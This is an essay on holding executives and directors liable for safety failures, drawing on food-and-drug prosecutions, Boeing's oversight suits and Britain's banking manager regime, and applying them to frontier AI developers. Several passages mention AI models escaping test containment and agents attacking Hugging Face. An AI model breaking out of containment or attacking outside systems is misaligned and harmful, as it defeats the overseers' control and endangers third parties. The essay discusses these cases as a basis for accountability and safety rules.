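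The DeCosters appealed, arguing that the Constitution forbids imprisoning people for an offence they did not know about. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument by two votes to one in *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016). Judge Diana Murphy wrote that they were going to prison for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for their employees' acts. They had eliminated salmonella from their farms in Maine by following consultants' advice, but had not carried out the same measures effectively in Iowa. She added that three months was a short sentence and that a misdemeanour conviction would not brand them as felons.

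Judge Raymond Gruender cast the second vote, but only because the DeCosters had been negligent. He believed that imprisoning an executive solely for a subordinate's offence would raise serious constitutional doubts, and read *Park* as requiring negligence. Judge Arlen Beam dissented. He argued that prison requires a guilty mind, and pointed out that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison. Federal rules did not require Quality Egg to test its eggs until July 2010, and the charges concerned shipments that summer. Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied* notes that three of the court's judges voted to rehear the case, which was not enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2017.

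Both judges in the majority relied on the DeCosters' negligence, so the decision does not establish that an executive who took reasonable care can go to prison. But no jury had found them negligent; they had agreed to let the judge decide the facts for sentencing on the balance of probabilities. If Gruender is right that negligence is part of the offence, an executive who goes to trial can require prosecutors to prove negligence beyond reasonable doubt.

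### Is the rule fair, and does it deter?

Requiring proof of knowledge would reward executives for staying ignorant. An egg producer who ordered no tests and read no reports would be safer from prosecution than one who ordered tests and read the results. Under *Park*, ignorance offers little protection, so an executive gains by looking for problems early enough to fix them. Sepinwall (2014), in *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility*, defends the doctrine by arguing that executives share responsibility for their corporation's crimes. This argument is harder to accept when the punishment is prison, because someone can share responsibility for an organisation without having personally done anything wrong.

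The negligence reading answers much of the complaint about unfairness. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit criminal liability under the Act to violations committed wilfully or through gross negligence, but House and Senate negotiators removed the amendment. That weakens Frank Murphy's objection that Congress had not chosen to punish ordinary carelessness. His complaint about fair warning is still sound, because an executive can't easily tell in advance how much supervision a jury will consider adequate.

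In *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus*, Hasnas (2019) argues that extending the doctrine would probably increase corporate crime and hinder efforts to build law-abiding corporate cultures. For example, an executive who discovers a past violation may be guilty however honestly he responds, so he may prefer to hide it. Prosecutors can reduce this danger by declining to charge executives who report promptly, but writing that protection into the statute would be more reliable.

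Prosecutors also rarely use the doctrine. Diana Murphy's opinion cited only two earlier prison sentences under the same provisions, from 1943 and 2011, and three Purdue Pharma executives who pleaded guilty in 2007 avoided prison. The defendant in the 2011 case had personally taken part in decisions to run unauthorised clinical trials on people. Katten reports that the FDA removed from its manual a requirement that an executive have known of and taken part in a violation before the agency would pursue a case. This leaves officials with wide discretion over whom to prosecute.

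Using the doctrine rarely also weakens deterrence. Suppose an executive would pay $5 million to avoid three months in prison. If the chance of such a sentence is 1 in 1,000, avoiding the risk is worth only $5,000 to him, and he will not reorganise his company because of it. If a warning letter raises the chance to 1 in 20, avoiding the risk is worth $250,000, which should be enough to make him visit the warehouse. The doctrine probably deters best when inspectors write to executives by name and prosecutors follow up on the letters that executives ignore.

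### Why the doctrine does not reach most AI releases

The responsible corporate officer doctrine makes officers liable only for offences that a statute has already created. Food and drug law prohibits the sale of adulterated or misbranded goods, whatever the seller knew. The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act expressly allow prosecutors to charge "any responsible corporate officer", although many of their offences require negligence or knowledge. No federal statute makes it a crime to release an unsafe AI model or to test one without adequate containment, so a prosecutor could prove that a chief executive had complete authority over a release and still have no offence to charge.

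Companies that food and drug law already covers are an exception. If a manufacturer sells an AI system as a medical device and the device is adulterated or misbranded, the manufacturer's executives are in the same legal position as Park. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the Justice Department to use the Park doctrine in cases involving AI, and advises executives of companies the Act covers on how to reduce their risk.

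Slabe cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* as precedents for his proposed failure-to-prevent offence. But that offence would apply only to companies, so Congress would have to write a separate provision to hold their officers liable.

### What an AI statute would have to contain

The violation is the hardest part to define. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Acme's food made anyone ill, because the Act also forbids holding food in conditions where it may become contaminated. An equivalent AI offence would punish dangerous conditions before a disaster. For example, it could forbid a company to test a model with advanced hacking abilities in an environment with an unapproved internet connection, even if the model never uses it.

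However, a hidden weakness in a test environment is harder to recognise than rodent droppings. Congress or a regulator would therefore need to list specific duties, such as checking for outside connections before each test, monitoring the model throughout, and giving someone the power to shut it down. Breaching a listed duty would be the violation. Simply requiring "adequate containment" would repeat the vagueness that Stewart criticised.

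Congress could define which officers are liable by borrowing from a civil model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill covers people who control a developer because they manage, from day to day, how its models are built, tested or released, and it excludes passive investors and board members without such authority. This is much clearer than "a responsible share". The bill's definition of harm would be less useful here. The offence is meant to make executives prevent disasters, but the definition is met only after at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

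A defence of powerlessness alone would be too narrow, since a chief executive can nearly always cancel a test. An officer who took reasonable care should also be acquitted. Once the officer produces evidence of that care, the prosecution should have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, as it must when an officer claims to have been powerless.

If prosecutors need not prove knowledge, the penalty has to be modest. A maximum of one year in prison would follow the food and drug law. A $100,000 fine would mean little to most technology founders, so it would be useful to add a larger one that the company could not reimburse. Banning offenders from running an AI company might deter them more than prison or a fine, but it would weaken the constitutional case for the law. Judge Diana Murphy upheld the DeCosters' sentences partly because the record showed no further civil sanctions.

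Longer prison sentences need more proof. Under workplace manslaughter laws that Slabe helped to introduce in Australia, officers can face up to 25 years in prison, but only where negligence causes a death. Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 with a maximum sentence of 20 years for individuals. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that they had not yet released the full text. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned technology to include systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. An executive might develop such a system without realising it, so a 20-year sentence would be hard to justify unless prosecutors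 had to prove that the executive knew.

### A chief executive who delegated containment

Suppose Congress enacts such a statute, and a chief executive puts a deputy in charge of containing a model that can break into computer networks during a test. The deputy forgets to check for outside connections, and the model reaches the internet. Prosecutors can easily prove the violation and the chief executive's authority over the test. She cannot claim she was powerless, because she could have cancelled the test. But if she chose a qualified deputy, gave him enough staff and paid outsiders to check his work, she should be acquitted because she took reasonable care.

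Suppose that another model had escaped six months earlier, from a test run by the same deputy. The chief executive received a report, asked the company's lawyer about it and learned that the deputy was fixing the problem. She then allowed the next test to go ahead. Her position is almost the same as Park's after the Philadelphia letter. A careful executive would have stopped similar tests until someone outside the deputy's team had confirmed that the fix worked.

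If the deputy had hidden the first escape from the chief executive, the verdict should depend on whether anyone else could have told her. A chief executive who hears about containment only from the person responsible for it has not taken much care. If she had set up a separate reporting line and the deputy had also deceived the people on it, a jury should acquit her.

The deputy could be guilty in every version, because the doctrine can apply to several officers at once. Prosecutors might charge only him, since his failure is the easiest to prove. To make that less likely, Congress could require the chief executive to approve each dangerous test personally, after reading a report on earlier escapes.

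## Boeing: directors sued for failing to watch safety

Shareholders can sue a company's directors for ignoring a serious danger even when no criminal statute covers it. These suits rely on the duty of oversight, which requires directors and officers to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them and to heed those reports. Judges in Delaware, the legal home of OpenAI and many other large American companies, developed this duty. Its best-known application to product safety followed the 2018 and 2019 crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which killed 346 people.

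### Two ways to breach the duty

Lawyers call these suits Caremark claims, after Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. In 1996 its shareholders' suit came before the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure their company has a reasonable reporting system. He also called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

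The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable*, directors breach the duty if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Directors usually commit the second kind of breach by ignoring red flags, which are warnings of serious wrongdoing or danger.

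Either way, shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their responsibilities. This resembles recklessness, but the directors must know that they are failing in their duty, not just that they are running a risk. A director who reads a safety report and badly misjudges it has not acted in bad faith.

Shareholders rarely got past this requirement until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a suit against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Listeria in its products had killed three people. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company with a single product, yet the board had no committee on it and no process for managers to report on it, according to Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026). The board's minutes recorded no discussion of food safety, even though managers were receiving positive listeria tests. The directors replied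 that Blue Bell complied with food regulations. The court let the suit proceed. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports the court's holding that compliance did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety.

Directors learn most of what they know from managers. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster held that officers owe a duty of oversight too. An officer's duty normally covers only the part of the business that the officer runs, and it includes passing serious warnings upward. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the global head of personnel, of disregarding sexual harassment at the company and taking part in it. According to the law firm Duane Morris, Laster dismissed the claim against Fairhurst a few weeks later because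 McDonald's directors were still entitled to decide whether the company should sue him.

### What Boeing's board lacked

The 737 MAX tended to pitch upward because of where Boeing placed its engines. Boeing added software to push the nose down, but the software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing did not explain it adequately to pilots or regulators. In both crashes, the software forced the plane down.

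New York State's and Colorado's public pension funds led the shareholders' suit. It was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and the company receives any damages. A board normally decides whether its company sues, so the shareholders first had to show, in detail and before any trial, that a majority of Boeing's directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, called this "extremely difficult" but held that, assuming their allegations were true, the shareholders had done it for both kinds of breach.

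No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but focused on financial risk, and it never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the plane's development to its grounding in March 2019. A former director, John Briggs, had observed that the board had no tools to oversee safety. Yet in 2013 regulators had grounded another Boeing model after battery fires, and in 2015 the company had agreed to pay a $12 million fine over a series of safety and quality problems.

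Zurn treated the first crash as a red flag. According to the shareholders, the directors handled it as a publicity and litigation problem and accepted managers' assurances that the plane was safe, without investigating for themselves. The second plane crashed less than five months later.

However, she dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, including the chief engineer, because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide whether to sue them. The people best placed to know about the software therefore left the case unless they also sat on the board, while outside directors who knew much less remained.

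The directors settled for $237.5 million, a sum JD Supra called "staggering". Their insurers paid all of it to Boeing. The settlement also required Boeing to appoint a director with safety experience and an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns, which probably did more for passengers than the payment did.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by misleading it about the software. They agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company paid $2.5 billion, mostly to compensate airlines, and improved its compliance. The agreement attributed the deception to two technical pilots and stated that senior management had not facilitated it.

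Prosecutors tried only one individual, Mark Forkner, who had been the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot and had dealt with the FAA on pilot training. Their evidence included a 2016 message telling a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about a change to the software and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. Volkswagen's Oliver Schmidt, who went to prison for what he told regulators, had admitted that he knew about the software when he met them.

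Relatives of the victims challenged Boeing's agreement because prosecutors had concealed it from them. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, argues in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that if Boeing had told the truth, the FAA would have required training that would have prevented both crashes. Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in 2022 that prosecutors had violated the families' right to be consulted, but that he had no power to give them a remedy.

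On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years ended, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May, prosecutors decided that Boeing had breached the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors dropped their demand for a guilty plea.

The new deal cost Boeing about $1.1 billion. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) gives the main sums as $444.5 million for the families, or nearly $1.3 million per victim, a $243.6 million fine and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality programmes. Prosecutors defended the deal partly by saying a jury might acquit the company, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he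 thought the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability". An appeals court upheld his decision in March 2026. In May it refused to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

Boeing therefore paid heavily but has not been convicted, and no senior manager stood trial. The shareholders' suit was the only one of these proceedings that made the directors defend their own conduct.

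### Why the duty deters less than it seems to

The duty of oversight protects the company and its shareholders, not the people its products injure. Suppose a board ignores a danger and users lose $1 billion, but the company has to pay them only $200 million because most of them cannot prove who caused their loss. The company has lost $200 million plus its legal costs and any damage to its business. The directors owe nothing for the other $800 million, so they face a smaller threat when their company avoids paying for harm.

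Meta's lawyers made a related argument in 2024, when shareholders accused its leaders of tolerating human trafficking and child sexual exploitation on its platforms. ABC News' *Meta attorneys ask judge to dismiss shareholder suit* reported that the lawyers said the suit should fail because Meta had suffered no "corporate trauma". The shareholders cited legal bills and a falling share price as harm to the company. If Meta's argument is right, a board that ignores a profitable danger is safe from this kind of suit until the danger costs the company money.

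Charter clauses weaken the duty further. Since 1986 Delaware has allowed a company's charter to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, and most large companies have such a clause. The clause cannot excuse bad faith, so shareholders have to allege bad faith. A director who skims every safety report may be grossly negligent and still owe no damages. Since 2022 charters have been able to excuse officers too, but not from claims that belong to the company. A safety chief who carelessly failed to pass on a warning could still owe the company damages if the board chose to sue.

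Insurance removes most of the remaining financial threat to directors, as it did at Boeing. This is because Delaware law lets a company insure its directors even against settlements that the company could not itself reimburse.

Shareholders also need evidence before they sue. Section 220 of Delaware's company law lets them inspect certain company records, and Weil Gotshal (2021) concluded from the Boeing ruling that boards should document their safety work in a form they can hand over. In March 2025 Delaware limited these inspections mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board presentations. These can still help shareholders if they don't mention safety, because judges may infer that the board never discussed it. But the best evidence of bad faith is an email in which a director admits to ignoring a warning, and shareholders will now find it much harder to get one before they sue.

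### The door plug and the limits of good reporting

Boeing's board set up an aerospace safety committee in August 2019, two years before the ruling against the directors. After the door plug blew out, shareholders sued again. Investigators had found that factory workers removed four bolts during a repair, did not put them back and did not record the removal.

Zurn, by then a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, also heard this case and dismissed it in August 2026. Ninety-five pages of the complaint recited reports that the board had received, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. Some of the alleged red flags were unrelated to door plugs, and the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality. Zurn warned that the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

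That is a sensible answer to the problem Arlen identified, because directors who feared that any report could later prove bad faith would ask for fewer reports. But the ruling also makes the duty fairly easy to satisfy. Directors who receive regular reports and respond in some reasonable way owe nothing if the response is inadequate. Boeing's new committee met this standard but did not prevent the missing bolts.

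Directors find it harder to defend themselves by pointing to procedures when they have received specific warnings. In January 2026 Chancellor Kathleen McCormick let claims proceed against some directors and officers of eXp World Holdings, an estate agency, who allegedly ignored reports of sexual assault. She held that superficial action may not be enough once the board knows of credible reports, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*.

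### When model safety is the board's business

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) noted that as of May 2026 no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk. But frontier developers that sell little besides AI models are close to Blue Bell's position. If a model causes a disaster, the whole business is at risk, so a board that received no regular reports on model safety would be hard to defend.

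Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their directors could argue that model safety is one risk among many. Boeing is a partial comparison. Commercial aircraft brought in about 62% of its revenue in 2017, so a product can be mission critical without being the company's only one. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A model that earns 5% of a company's income but could help someone attack a power grid needs more of the board's attention than a safe product that earns 50%.

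Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* extends the duty to companies that merely use AI, and gives the example of a chief executive whose AI-drafted answers misstate the company's compliance with disclosure rules. That stretches the duty too far, because such a mistake is embarrassing but far less serious than contaminated ice cream or an airliner crash.

A more serious obstacle is that lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers business risks or only compliance with the law. Laster raised this at the Meta hearing and suggested that a "massive child porn problem" might qualify even as a business risk. Zurn's 2026 ruling lets directors use their discretion over business risks but not disobey clear legal obligations. AI developers have few detailed safety rules to obey, unlike aviation and food companies. California's frontier AI law helps because it requires large developers to publish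 a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. Directors who knowingly let their company break its own framework would have a much weaker defence than directors who accepted a risk that no law addressed.

### What a written warning does to a claim of ignorance

Incident reports and safety teams' warnings can show that directors knew of a danger only if the board received them. OpenAI missed several signs in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. If those signs never got beyond the research staff, a shareholder could not accuse the directors of ignoring them. The shareholder would have to argue that the board had no system for hearing about escaped agents, or that an officer knew and failed to tell the board.

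OpenAI's directors can hardly claim ignorance now that the company has published its report on the attack, but they can point to the changes it has made. After the 2026 Boeing ruling, those changes would probably protect them unless they knew the new safeguards were not working.

Warnings at Meta went higher up the company. 444's *Zuckerberg jóváhagyta, hogy kiskorúak is beszélhessenek szexbotokkal* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on filings in New Mexico's lawsuit. According to the filings, Meta's head of child safety policy wrote in January 2024 that letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors would be neither advisable nor defensible. That March, employees wrote that they had pushed for parental controls, but that the managers in charge of generative AI had resisted and called it Mark Zuckerberg's decision. Meta said the state had chosen its documents selectively.

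If the messages are accurate, Zuckerberg, who is a director as well as chief executive, could not easily claim ignorance. But shareholders who want to sue on Meta's behalf generally have to disqualify at least half of its board. They would need to show that other directors had also seen the warnings or were too dependent on Zuckerberg to judge him fairly. A safety team that wants its warnings to count should therefore send them to a board committee as well as the chief executive. The directors then have to respond, and the minutes will record whether they did.

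### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. A board can therefore hold back a profitable model for the public's sake with less fear of complaints from shareholders.

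This form of company does much less to punish a board that releases a dangerous model. People harmed by the model cannot sue over how the directors balanced competing interests. Only shareholders can, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, they would need $10 billion in shares. They would also have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, were poorly informed or made a decision that no sensible person would approve. Shareholders can still bring ordinary Caremark claims without meeting the 2% threshold.

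OpenAI's directors are under a stricter commitment. When the company reorganised in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general got it to agree that the directors of OpenAI Group would consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions. An attorney general is likely to enforce that promise better than investors would, because investors may gain from the fast release that the promise is meant to prevent.

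### Shareholder suits by December 2026

No shareholder oversight suit over the safety of a frontier AI model appears to have reached the courts by early December 2026, although an obscure filing could have escaped notice. The closest AI case began in November, when a shareholder sued Alphabet's board in a California federal court, alleging that the directors ignored red flags about the company unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints (Eslinger, 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). That suit concerns copyright and biometric privacy, not dangerous behaviour by the models.

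Lawsuits over child safety are closer parallels. *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal* (Berg, 2026) describes a suit filed five days later, which accuses Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders of ignoring predators and designing the company's platforms to addict teenagers. Meta had recently agreed to a $17 billion settlement with state authorities, so it will be harder for its lawyers to argue that the company has suffered no loss. Roblox's directors face a similar suit over their gaming platform. In September they argued that they had consistently monitored safety risks (Rutz, 2026, *Roblox Brass Seek Exit From Insider Trading, Child Safety Suit*), a month after Boeing's directors won with much the same defence.

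OpenAI's ownership helps explain why its directors have not faced such a suit over Hugging Face. Shareholders of a private company can bring one, as Blue Bell's did, but the large investors and employees who own most of a private AI developer have little wish to damage it. If OpenAI sells shares to the public, thousands of new owners will be able to sue its directors over later failures, but generally not over the July attack, because Delaware requires a shareholder to have owned shares when the alleged wrong happened.

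## British banks: naming the manager responsible in advance

Since March 2016, Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required each bank to record, before anything goes wrong, which senior manager is responsible for which part of its business. This requirement is the core of the regime, and it is meant to avoid what happened after the Boeing crashes, when prosecutors put only a technical pilot on trial.

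### Why Parliament wanted names

British taxpayers rescued several banks in the 2008 financial crisis, but regulators punished very few of the people who had run them. At HBOS, one of the largest failures, the regulator fined only one executive. Peter Cummings, the head of corporate lending, paid £500,000.

A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", according to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Risky decisions had passed through committees, and many employees reported to more than one boss. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn notes that this made it hard for regulators to identify who was responsible for a breach. The commission was willing to let managers delegate, but it wanted one person to remain responsible afterwards, because it believed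 that otherwise nobody would be.

### What the regime requires

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

A bank's chief executive, head of finance and chair of the risk committee each need a regulator's approval before taking the job. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank combines these in a map of who manages what. The bank must assign certain duties, such as overseeing outside suppliers, to a named person, so a regulator can see before a failure whether anyone is in charge of them. Staff below this level who could do serious harm need a certificate of fitness from their employer every year.

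Conduct rules require all financial staff to act with integrity and reasonable care and to be open with regulators. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, keep it within the rules and supervise the people to whom they delegate. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can fine the manager responsible for that area, but only if it shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had, but dropped the idea in 2016 after banks objected. Slabe's proposed AI offence would therefore put a burden of proof on companies that Parliament decided not to put on individual bankers.

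Banks also have to hold back part of a senior manager's bonus for several years. If a failure is discovered, they can cancel the unpaid part and "claw back" money already paid. Rules from 2015 required banks to keep the right to claw back a bonus for at least seven years. Managers therefore gain less by leaving before the harm is discovered, since the bank can still recover their bonuses after they leave. An AI developer could treat its executives' share awards in the same way, although that would not affect shares a founder has owned from the start.

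The PRA counted nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018 that led firms to cut someone's variable pay, but it could not show that the new regime had made the cuts larger or more frequent. In 2025 the regulators shortened the deferral period for senior bankers, which leaves less money at risk when a problem takes years to emerge.

Parliament also made it a crime for a senior manager to take, or not prevent, a decision that causes a bank to fail. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew the decision might cause the failure and that the manager's conduct fell far below the standard one could reasonably expect. They do not appear to have charged anyone. The offence does not cover a manager whose risky decision harms millions of customers but does not cause the bank to fail.

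### TSB's computer migration

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, still ran on the computers of its former owner, Lloyds, when the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over in 2015. Sabadell wanted to move TSB to a new version of its own system, which its technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. That October TSB hired Carlos Abarca as chief information officer. He had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, and his new job included supervising that company.

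The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) lists his responsibilities as TSB's information technology, the design and management of the migration, and the relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt the bank's services.

SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no direct contracts. In October 2017 a report warned TSB's board that the bank still did not understand the risks this created. By then TSB had begun moving a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and each had run into problems. Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could manage the rest.

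On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca that it expected the system to be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and one of its four most important suppliers had not yet confirmed that it was ready. Most of the confirmations that did arrive included caveats about outstanding work. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter or check whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it. On 17 April he assured the board in one paragraph that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The directors received a 972-page memorandum on the migration, but not the letter.

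TSB switched systems that weekend. The customers' data moved safely, but online, telephone and branch banking all broke down, and TSB could not realistically return to Lloyds' computers. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it.

The immediate causes were faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA argued that Abarca had treated a supplier's expectations as proof of readiness, and that a careful person in his job would have investigated further. It did not have to show that he had caused the faults or known about them. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that the findings concern his own conduct. It remained to be seen whether a regulator would fine a manager for misconduct by subordinates.

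### A fine of about five weeks' pay

The PRA fined TSB £18.9 million and the FCA fined it £29.75 million, a total of £48.65 million. Abarca paid £81,620, about one six-hundredth as much, five years after the migration. The PRA started with 15% of his previous year's income of about £777,000 and took off 30% because he settled. The fine equalled about five and a half weeks of his gross pay.

The PRA considered raising the fine to deter others but decided this was unnecessary, which is hard to accept. If postponing a launch would cost a manager a £100,000 bonus, a fine of £81,620 is not enough to change the decision, even if the manager is certain to pay it. Damage to a manager's reputation may matter more than the money. The bank's costs were far larger. Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures* puts remediation and compensation at £366 million, and the chief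 executive lost his job.

There is a case for leniency, however. The PRA did not find that Abarca had been reckless or dishonest. He had already helped persuade TSB to postpone the migration once, and the PRA accepted that he had not intended to go ahead before the system was ready.

Abarca was also the only person the regulators fined over the migration, although the board had approved it and any director could have asked to see SABIS's letter. Naming one manager for each risk makes it easier to find someone to punish, but it can make the manager's colleagues less likely to ask questions. Abarca was still a much fairer target than Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber test driver, because he had the authority and the time to demand better evidence.

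### Has it made bankers more careful?

Bankers mostly say the regime works. In the PRA's 2020 survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said it had improved behaviour in the industry. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the survey covered fewer than 10% of the 1,500 firms concerned. A small sample can still be representative. The bigger problem is that the managers were answering their own regulator, and the PRA itself advised caution for this reason.

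A survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is more persuasive. In 2016, 58% agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and by 2019 the figure was 66%. But the 2019 survey covered a wider range of staff, and there was no comparison with an industry without such a regime.

The regime also gave people a reason to avoid responsibility. When it began, some bankers turned down senior posts or played down their importance to stay outside it, according to Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in*.

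Penalties are rare. In the best-known case, Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, lost about £1.1 million in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. That figure, given by Jones, appears to combine the regulators' fines with a cut to his bonus. Between January 2022 and late 2024 the FCA closed 32 investigations into senior managers. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, its reply to a freedom of information request, shows that two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 in no formal action. In the other two, the FCA dropped the alleged breaches of the regime during the investigations. It opened one new case in the first ten months of 2024, down from 11 in 2023. It opened seven in the following nine months, according to the law firm Ashurst.

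Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA* estimates that about 0.02% of senior management roles (1 in 5,000) are under FCA investigation at any time. So few managers are penalised that it is hard to believe fear of a penalty changes many of their decisions. A closed case isn't necessarily a failure, though, because some managers will have done nothing wrong.

The FCA has responded to complaints about delay by saying that it now conducts fewer investigations and finishes them faster. In March 2025 it told Parliament that none of the investigations into regulated firms it had opened since April 2023 had been closed without action, according to WilmerHale's *FCA Enforcement Trends In 2025 And Expectations For 2026* (2026). Because that record covers firms, it provides little information about managers.

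The PRA's better reply is that the regime is mainly a tool for supervision. When its supervisors find a risk, they increasingly ask the bank to name the senior manager who will deal with it, and around 70% of them said in 2019 that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. This could make managers more careful even without fines. This effect depends on a regulator that visits often and knows what to ask, which Britain has for banks but not for AI developers.

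### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government and both regulators set out to halve the regime's administrative burden. The regulators' first changes, most of which took effect in April 2026, simplified rules such as those on criminal record checks, references and temporary replacements.

The larger changes need legislation. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes removing the annual certificates from statute and letting firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval. It also proposes repealing the statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities and leaving the regulators to decide what to require. Most respondents supported the plans, but a minority worried about unsuitable appointments and weaker accountability below the top level. In the House of Lords, which still had the bill in early July, Lord Sikka called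 it part of the dismantling of the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, as Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate* records.

Losing the certificates probably matters little, since several firms told the Treasury that they had become a formality. The statements of responsibilities are more valuable, because without one the PRA would have had to argue about whether Abarca was in charge of SABIS. The regulators can keep the statements in their own rules, but they will also find it easier to weaken them.

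### Managers and AI in finance

More than 75% of British financial firms use AI, and a bank's managers are responsible for it under the same rules as for any other system. In 2022, the regulators asked whether firms should also name one senior manager responsible for AI. Most respondents thought the existing roles were sufficient.

How much a manager must understand is less clear. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach and asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). The guidance would cover how well senior managers need to understand the AI systems they oversee and, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*, the level of assurance expected of them. Abarca's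 case suggests, as a partial answer, that a manager need not be able to inspect a model's code but should ask what tests it has passed before accepting a supplier's word that it is safe.

### A responsibility map for a frontier developer

A frontier developer could divide responsibility in a similar way. The job titles below are only examples.

| Area | Named manager | Reasonable steps |
|---|---|---|
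| Training | Head of research | Test for dangerous abilities at set points and stop the run if the results require it |
| Containment | Head of security | Have someone outside the team check the test environment, and make sure a person reads the alerts |
| Release | Head of product | Read the full test results and the safety team's objections, and record why any unfinished test can wait |
| Incident reporting | Chief safety officer | Collect every loss of control, warn the other managers and inform the authorities |

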